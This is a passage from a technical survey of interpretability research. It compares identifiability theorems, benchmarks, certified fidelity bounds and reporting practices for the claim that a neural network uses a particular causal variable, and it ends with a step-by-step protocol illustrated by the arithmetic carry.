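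In the two-variable network with $h = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$ and output $z_1$, the method would find the right variable, $h_1 + h_2 = 2z_1$. But it can't distinguish the earlier steering vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It therefore shows how to read $z_1$ from the layer and which shifts change it, but not which of those shifts leaves $z_2$ unchanged.

With several causes, the requirement that each cause use its own separate set of low-level variables creates a more serious problem. Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution with the largest possible number of causes is also unique, up to order and scale, provided that no influences cancel. Now suppose the output is $z_1 + 2z_2$, which equals $1.5h_1 - 0.5h_2$, and that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent too, and the unique solution with two causes consists of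 $h_1$ and $h_2$, the activations the researcher started with. The requirement makes the solution unique by excluding encodings in which causes share activations, but those encodings are the reason the search was needed.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, allow the maps to be non-linear. They add small random amounts to the actions of a trained agent, such as a robot that plays table tennis, and look for the cause of its total reward. Their uniqueness theorem covers a single cause in a model with additive noise. If a reduction exactly predicts the result of every possible shift, it is unique up to a scaling factor and an added constant. Such a reduction may not exist, but they construct one family of models for which it does. The condition also covers enormous shifts, which in a network would be far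 off-support.

### Changing several concepts at once

The interventions discussed so far change activations, and the analyst infers the high-level variables from the effects. The analyst can instead change the high-level variables through the input, but often can't change them one at a time. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) determines what the analyst can still recover in that case.

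The data are pairs of observations from before and after a hard intervention on an unknown set of latent variables. A variable keeps its value across the pair if it is neither a target nor downstream of one. Under the theorem, two variables belong to the same block if every set of unchanged variables contains both or neither. The analyst can recover each block and the causal arrows between blocks, but not the arrangement inside a block.

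Take three concepts with no arrows between them.

| Sets that change | Sets that stay the same | What she recovers |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {3}, {2}, {1} | each concept |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {3}, {2} | each concept |
| {1, 2}, {3} | {3}, {1, 2} | concept 3, and a blend of 1 and 2 |

In the first row, no concept changes alone, yet she recovers all three. In the second, concept 1 changes in every pair, but she still identifies it as what remains once the other two are known. In the third, one concept changes alone, but no pair separates the other two.

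The same data are less informative when some concepts cause others. If concept 1 causes concept 2 and concept 2 causes concept 3, then changing 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, changes all three. Only the pairs that change 2 and 3 leave any concept unchanged, and that concept is 1, so 2 and 3 cannot be separated. Adding pairs that change only concept 3 would separate them. If the added pairs changed only concept 2 instead, then by a second theorem they would recover concept 2 as a variable, but not how it is connected to concept 3.

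Li and colleagues mention activation patching as a way to produce such pairs, but the two-variable network shows why it may not help. Some single-activation patches did nothing or led off-support, and all the other patches flipped both variables. By the theorem, patches that always change both variables leave them in the same block.

Pairs of ordinary inputs fit the theorem better, but the theorem requires every variable to be continuous and to have some noise of its own. The carry is discrete and has no noise of its own. Pairs of sums that differ in a single ones digit are not enough to identify C, even though the unchanged sets, $\{b_1\}$ and $\{a_1\}$, put $a_1$, $b_1$ and C in three different blocks. C is completely determined by the two digits, so a coordinate that holds $C + a_1$ fits all these pairs as well as one that holds C.

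Whether a block is enough depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the block that contains a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires individual variables. Sorting inputs into two kinds requires the least, because any invertible linear recoding of the activations preserves a boundary between them. To patch only the carry, the researcher needs the carry in one block and everything else in another, with no mixing between the two.

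### Selecting examples instead of intervening

Some results need no intervention. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) treats a concept as a linear function of the latent variables, $\langle a, z\rangle$, and uses collections of examples in which that concept is close to a chosen value $b$. For instance, a researcher could make one collection of texts with formality near 2 on some scale and another with formality near 1. The selection is noisy, so the probability that an example enters a collection depends on how far its concept value is from $b$.

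Assume that this probability follows a Gaussian curve with variance σ². Dividing the distributions of two collections, with target values b and b′, removes everything that they share:

$$\log \frac{p_b(h)}{p_{b'}(h)} = \frac{b - b'}{\sigma^2}\,\langle a, z\rangle + \text{constant}$$

A classifier trained well to distinguish the two collections learns the left side. The right side is the concept, up to scale and an additive constant. The calculation works even if the activations encode the latent variables non-linearly, as long as different values of those variables always give different activations. It also works if the concept is correlated with others. For example, if formal texts tend to be longer, length cancels because texts of equal formality have the same length distribution in both collections. It no longer cancels if length influences the people who rate formality.

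This lets the researcher reliably read the concept from a layer, but like the reduction above, it doesn't let her change the concept without changing anything else.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask what can be recovered from activations alone. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and make one set of assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and another about how they are mixed. Their main theorem is that the remaining ambiguity consists of the recodings that both sets of assumptions allow. If the mixing is linear, for example, only linear recodings remain. Also assuming that the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian leaves only changes of order and scale, which is the classical theorem again. The framework also covers interventions, which require a recoding to be compatible with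 the data from every environment.

Sparsity is the case closest to current practice. If at most s concepts are active at a time, every combination of s concepts occurs, and any 2s of the concepts' directions are linearly independent, then the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale, even if they outnumber the activations. For example, with two activations and three concepts along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), of which only one is ever active, all the activation vectors lie on three lines, and each line gives one concept's direction. If two concepts could be active at once, the vectors would fill the plane and the lines could no longer be distinguished. The condition above would then require four linearly independent directions, which two activations can't provide.

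Ordinary sparse autoencoders encourage sparsity but do not guarantee these conditions. Squires and Ravikumar cite evidence that training the same autoencoder on the same data with different random seeds can produce very different features.

### From pairs to a patch, in the linear case

If a layer encodes its variables linearly, natural pairs can supply everything needed for a patch. Let $h = Mz$, where column $m_k$ of the matrix M is the direction in which $z_k$ moves the activations. When two inputs differ only in $z_k$, subtracting their activations gives

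$$h' - h = (z_k' - z_k)\,m_k$$

which is that column up to scale. One such pair for each variable gives all the columns. If M is invertible, row k of its inverse, $r_k$, reads $z_k$ from the activations, and the patch that moves $z_k$ from source to base is

$$\tilde h = h_b + \big(r_k \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,m_k$$

The unknown scale doesn't matter, because doubling $m_k$ halves $r_k$.

For example, let $h = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_2)$. The columns are $(1, 0)$ for $z_1$ and $(1, 1)$ for $z_2$. The base has $z = (1, 0)$ and the source has $z = (0, 1)$, so $h_b = (1, 0)$ and $h_s = (1, 1)$. Replacing the base's $z_2$ with the source's should give $z = (1, 1)$, so $h = (2, 1)$.

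An orthogonal patch, such as the rotation-based patch in distributed alignment search, reads and writes along the same direction. Along (1, 1), it projects the difference $h_s - h_b = (0, 1)$ onto that direction, which gives (0.5, 0.5), and adds this to the base. In the result, (1.5, 0.5), $z_2$ is 0.5 instead of 1, because reading along (1, 1) also measures $z_1$, which is lower in the source. Along (0, 1), the patch reads $z_2$ correctly, but the result is (1, 1), where $z_1$ has changed from 1 to 0. No other single direction works, because only writing along (1, 1) leaves $z_1$ unchanged. The patch that uses the inverse reads a difference of 1 along (0, 1) and writes it along (1, 1), which gives the correct result, (2, 1).

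A general linear map trained on outputs can also read along one direction and write along another, so it can link two unrelated directions. Here the pairs determine both directions before we look at any outputs. In the gender and verb example, changing "the man" to "the woman" moves only the first coordinate, so the patch would change only that coordinate and the verb would stay the same.

The researcher doesn't need every column to patch one variable. The vector $r_k$ must be insensitive to all the other variables, so it is perpendicular to the difference between any two inputs with the same $z_k$, whatever else changes between them. Enough such pairs determine $r_k$ up to scale. She then needs one pair that changes only $z_k$ to find the direction in which to write.

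For the carry, pairs of the first kind are easy to find, and a pair of the second kind doesn't exist. But if the activations are a sum of contributions from the digits and the carry, she can combine four sums:

$$m_C = h(17 + 25) - h(17 + 20) - h(10 + 25) + h(10 + 20)$$

Every digit appears as often with a plus as with a minus, so the digits cancel. Only the first sum has a carry, so only the carry's direction remains.

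This fails if the layer stores something she has left out. Suppose it also holds the ones digit of the answer, which is 2, 7, 5 and 0 in the four sums. These combine to 2 − 7 − 5 + 0 = −10, so the result is the carry direction minus ten times the ones-digit direction. If she uses it to remove the carry from 17 + 25, she also raises the stored ones digit from 2 to 12. Testing additivity on 13 + 24, a sum without a carry, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the ones digits cancel there (3 + 4 = 7). She can find it only by trying the patch and looking at the output, and only if later layers use the stored digit.

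### The families compared

In the table's last column, "network" means the result is stated or derived for a network's activations and holds if its assumptions do. "Analogy" means the theorem is about another kind of system. The first row covers the theorems on single latent variables from earlier sections.

| Family | Main assumptions | What it determines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard interventions on each latent variable, one or two apiece | injective mixing, and limits on the mixing or the distributions | variables and graph, up to order and scale | analogy |
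| Setting a whole layer and recording one output (Chalupka and colleagues) | no connection bypasses the layer | groups of states, which match the output itself | network |
| Setting a whole layer and recording many outputs (Chalupka and colleagues) | the same | finer groups, but not how they divide into variables | network |
| Shifting every activation, with one target (Kekić and colleagues) | linear model with Gaussian noise | one cause of the target, up to scale | analogy |
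| The same with non-linear maps (Kekić and colleagues) | additive noise, shifts of every size, and an exact reduction | one cause, up to scale and a constant | analogy |
| Pairs that change unknown sets of variables (Li and colleagues) | hard interventions, continuous variables, smooth invertible mixing | blocks of variables and the arrows between them | analogy |
| Examples selected by the value of a concept (*Learning Interpretable Concepts*) | selection depends on that concept alone, with Gaussian noise | how to read the concept, up to scale and a constant | network |
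| No intervention, sparse concepts (Squires and Ravikumar) | linear encoding, at most s concepts active, any 2s directions independent | concepts, up to order and scale | network |
| Pairs that change few concepts, in varied sets (Joshi and colleagues) | linear encoding, independent directions, continuous changes | changes in each concept, up to order and scale | network |
| Pairs that change only one variable, and pairs that leave it alone | linear encoding, and enough pairs of the second kind | a patch that changes that variable and no other | network |

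## How can a claimed variable be tested in practice?

Most of these guarantees rest on assumptions, such as linear encoding, that nobody can check directly in a language model. Researchers can instead test whether a method finds what they already know is there, either by labelling the inputs or by building a network that implements a known algorithm.

### Known concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew every sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then repeated some sentences so that positive sentiment and science occurred together more often, up to a perfect correlation. They changed only the data for training the autoencoders and probes, and kept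 the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed.

For each value of each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated with it best, then averaged these correlations. Probes, which learn from the labels, scored highest until the correlation between two of the values exceeded 0.9. Among the methods without labels, sparse shift autoencoders were the best or close to it. Their average stayed steady even when those two values were perfectly correlated, which Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts. This is surprising because, under the theorem, concepts that always change together can't be separated. The average covers all 11 values of the four concepts, and only two of them were correlated, so it may hide a failure on those two.

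Further measures showed that most features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might not change that feature's concept, but would have little effect on other concepts.

To test this, they set the best-correlated feature for a value to five times its highest training activation. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. If $\Delta_j(i)$ is the change in value j when they steer the feature for value i, the feature's selectivity is

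$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j(i)|}$$

where the sum covers the values of all other concepts. Independence swaps the roles: it divides the same effect by the total effect that other concepts' features have on value i. The table shows averages for three kinds of autoencoder. "Top-K" means that only the K most active features count for each input.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
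|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ordinary (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so steering typically changed the other concepts by more in total than it changed the intended value. But that total adds up many effects. For positive sentiment, it includes eight values of other concepts. If steering changes the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and those of each of the eight by 0.5, selectivity is only 0.5, although the intended effect is four times as large as any other. The side effects are real, but they don't mean that steering usually failed to produce the intended effect. Some of them may also come from the strength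 of the intervention, since no training sentence produced a value five times the maximum.

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² values of at least 0.98, so interactions between features can't explain the side effects. The two-variable network with $h = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$ shows how effects can add perfectly even though each activation changes both variables. Adding 1 to $h_1$ changes the variables by (0.5, 0.5), adding 1 to $h_2$ changes them by (0.5, −0.5), and doing both changes them by (1, 0).

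A likely reason is that the researchers chose each feature by how well it detects a concept, and the direction used to detect a variable need not be the one that changes it. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the features that detect a concept hardly overlap with those that control it. Their sentences are much simpler than ordinary text and cover only four concepts, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

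### Making the features nearly perpendicular

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce such side effects by changing the network. If an activation is a sum of feature directions $f_k$, each of length 1, and later computation reads feature k by projecting onto $f_k$, then adding an amount δ of feature j changes the reading of feature k by

$$\delta\, \langle f_k, f_j \rangle$$

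If two features have an overlap of 0.6, adding 1 unit of one raises the reading of the other by 0.6. Perpendicular features have zero overlap, so they don't interfere. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average output error after such an intervention, and part of that bound grows with the mean squared overlap. The overlaps can't all be zero because the autoencoder has 65,536 features, many more than the layer has activations, but a penalty during training can make them smaller.

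They trained an autoencoder with this penalty, froze its feature directions and inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, so that all information had to pass through it. Then they fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. For the test, they found 12 features for men's first names and took 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for one name became active, they switched it off and added the feature for another, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems was about the same. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated how many pages he writes in a year.

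Other measures give less clear results. Miller and colleagues compared each altered text with the original by the share of words kept in the same order.

| Penalty | Words that survived | Difference in active features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, though the confidence intervals for the surviving words overlap. The weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both. The task was also easy in one respect, because the solution to a word problem doesn't depend on the person's name. Swapping something the solution does depend on, such as a quantity, would be a harder test of whether only the right things change.

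These results concern a network that Miller and colleagues had altered to make its features easier to separate, so they don't show that the original Gemma encodes its variables in perpendicular directions. If it doesn't, imposing perpendicular features on it would give the wrong patches, as in the earlier example with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1).

### A benchmark for specified variables

*MIB* scores methods on how well they locate a variable that its designers have specified. A method must supply a location in the network, a map of the activations there, and the coordinates that hold the variable. Interchange interventions then test this choice on inputs not used in training. To make scores comparable, the designers fixed the source inputs for each base input in advance and excluded pairs where the network answers either input incorrectly.

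The benchmark's multiple-choice questions show why the choice of source inputs matters. The high-level model has one variable for the position of the right answer in the list and another for the answer letter. Suppose the base input labels its options A to D, with the right answer in position 4, and the source input labels them W to Z, with the right answer in position 2. Swapping in the source's position should give "B", while swapping in its letter should give "X". If both inputs used the labels A to D, either swap would give "B", so the test could not distinguish the two variables. The benchmark includes sources that change the position, the letters, or both.

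The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for the position on a set of school science questions, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| distributed alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| selected activations | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| selected principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |

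Distributed alignment search did best, and features from ready-made sparse autoencoders did worse than the plain activations. For the answer letter, three of the four methods reached at least 98% in the best layer of Llama-3.1. That is less impressive because a late layer may hold little except the answer, in which case almost any large patch will transfer the answer.

The position scores are much higher than the carry scores, but neither set has a known correct value, because nobody knows whether these networks have either variable.

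A public competition in 2025 extended the benchmark, but only one team entered the part on causal variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Its two methods, which used low-dimensional and non-linear maps, improved on the earlier scores. The improvement is hard to interpret because more flexible maps can score well without finding anything the network uses. The private test set for the task with names and recipients helps with this problem by using new names.

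### Networks with a known algorithm

A correct value exists when researchers build the algorithm into the network, as they did with the transformers compiled from short programs and the models with planted pathways. *MIB* adds a transformer trained to complete sentences with the recipient's name through a known circuit.

Because the circuit's connections are known, a method can be scored by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Patching each connection exactly, which the faster methods only approximate, scored 0.28, so it tended to rank connections in the circuit below those outside it.

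Yet exact patching scored best on the same task in GPT-2 small. Nobody knows the true circuit in that network, so the benchmark measures how closely the selected connections reproduce the full network's preference for the right name. The networks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a method that scores well on behaviour can do badly when the true circuit is known. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done badly where the circuit was known because the researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which misses effects that appear only when several change together.

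Networks whose variables are known are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find a carry variable that someone has built into a network, its failure to find one in Llama means little. Finding the variable is less informative if training has put it where the method can easily find it. A fair test would include networks that encode the same variable in different ways, and some that solve the task without it.

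### A certified score

Even on a good set of tests, a researcher runs only some of the possible patches. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows how to bound the score she would get from all of them. Let Y(X, I) be the result of intervention I on input X, on a scale from 0 to 1, such as 1 if the output matches the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The bounded quantity is the average

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\ I \sim \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

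where $\mathcal{D}$ is a stated distribution of inputs and $\Pi$ a stated distribution of interventions. If she decides beforehand to run n tests, her measured average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 patches and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

That guarantee fails if she checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to get a lucky result. She can fix this by dividing the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These amounts add up to δ, so the intervals hold at every n at once and she can stop whenever she likes. After 1,000 patches, the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

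She may also want to test more of the patches that look likely to fail. Suppose 10% of patches under $\Pi$ are difficult and always fail, while the rest succeed, so the true failure rate is 10%. If she draws half her patches from $\Pi$ and half from the difficult ones only, 55% of her patches will be difficult and fail. To correct for this, she weights each result by its patch's probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under her own sampling. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, and the weighted failure rate is 0.55 × 0.1/0.55, which is the true rate of 10%.

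She can change her sampling as often as she wants, as long as she sets the probabilities for each patch before seeing its result. Always drawing some share of the patches from $\Pi$ keeps the weights bounded, so that a few results with huge weights can't dominate the average. If half the patches come from $\Pi$, no weight can exceed 2. Adaptive sampling helps more with finding failures than with certifying high scores, where it can be slower than ordinary sampling.

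In the experiments, using intervals that narrow when results vary little reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. One experiment restored a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the recipient's name returned. For a set of 13 heads, certifying an average recovery of at least 90% took 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

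Such a certificate doesn't establish uniqueness. In the same experiment, sets of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all received certificates for at least 95%, so a certificate for one set is no evidence against another. A narrower interval also couldn't separate the two alignment maps for the small XOR network, because the exact average is 100% for both. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* therefore claims to solve an estimation problem, not an identification problem.

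The certificate also holds only for the stated interventions. The researcher removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped the remaining neurons' activations between images. The reduced network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%.

### Do papers state their assumptions?

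Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for stated identification assumptions in ten well-known papers. None had a section on them, though six discussed some. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, three did so with caveats, and two kept the score separate from the causal claim. One person classified all the papers, which were not a random sample.

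The two coders also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but they had only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so this result was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence about the papers. The coders also often disagreed on whether a paper states its assumptions at least in part. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they settled the disagreements. They think the low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. But unclear coding rules or the missing main texts could equally explain it.

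Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them, placing both the wording and the method on Pearl's three levels of causation. For example, they classed "the circuit" as counterfactual wording because it can imply that there is no other circuit. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure falls to 47% if claims whose only problem is a conventional verb or the word "the" are not counted among these.

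The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations under human oversight, and people checked 43 of the claims. Seven language models then repeated the classification. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the level of the method, 0.56 for the level of the claim and 0.56 for the gap between them. Joshi and colleagues had set a target of 0.6 for both levels, so agreement on the level of the claim fell short. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models.

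The coding rules explain part of this spread. The codebook classes "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an associational one. A probing result described with "encodes" would therefore have a gap of two levels under the codebook and none under the checklist. This makes "about half" a rough figure for how much wording is open to a stronger reading. It isn't an estimate of how many findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as one.

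Wording a claim carefully wouldn't show that it identifies the right variable either. "This patch changes the answer" is a modest claim made at the right level, but it can be true even when the patch acts on a parasite feature.

### Is success on the task enough?

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge their work by results on well-chosen practical tasks. As Joshi and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, researchers should choose tasks where success would advance a larger goal, and shouldn't use measures of the internal representation to decide what counts as progress. On this view, a researcher who can reliably change a model's behaviour doesn't need to prove that she has found a unique variable.

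This approach avoids the problem that autoencoders can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without finding anything the network uses. It also makes failure easy to see, because the name either appears in the text or doesn't.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the larger goal. It may not when several internal explanations would solve the task but some would fail elsewhere. They cite probes on autoencoder features that stop working when the inputs change. They argue that researchers can use identifiability to determine beforehand which assumption to check.

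The parasite feature for gender passes a task that requires changing the network's verbs, but someone who used it to predict those verbs would be wrong about "the woman". The pragmatic standard therefore rules out the feature only if the tasks include prediction as well as control.

Identifying a variable on one kind of input doesn't guarantee that the network uses it on another. A network might use a carry variable in written sums and something else in word problems, and even a perfect proof about the sums wouldn't reveal this. A researcher who makes a claim about a variable needs both theory and practical tests, because they address different questions.

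### A short protocol

Lin and Liu want each paper to state whether its claim is causal, name its identification strategy, list its assumptions and what would count against each, and explain how its conclusions would change if one failed. For a claim about a variable in a network, the results on patches and alignment maps suggest a more specific list, illustrated here with a study of the carry.

1. *Name the variable and the claim.* C is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more, and otherwise 0. The claim is that the network uses C at this layer to compute the tens digit, which is stronger than saying that a patch can change the tens digit.
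2. *Name the intervention family.* The patches swap coordinates between two-digit sums, drawn independently from a stated distribution. Report pairs with different carries separately, since a patch that does nothing passes when the carries agree.
3. *Name the map class.* The map is a rotation with one swapped coordinate, for example, and not any invertible function. State which layers and sizes the search tried, and which pairs it trained on.
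4. *State the remaining ambiguity.* The sign and scale of C don't matter, but two rival explanations do: the sum of the ones digits, and a direction that separates the inputs but affects the answer only during a patch.
5. *Describe a test that could fail, before running it.* Patching from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 32, and 37 would point to the sum of the ones digits. As a control, train the same kind of map to find a carry worth 3. If that search succeeds too, as it did in Llama-3.1, high accuracy is only weak evidence for the real carry.
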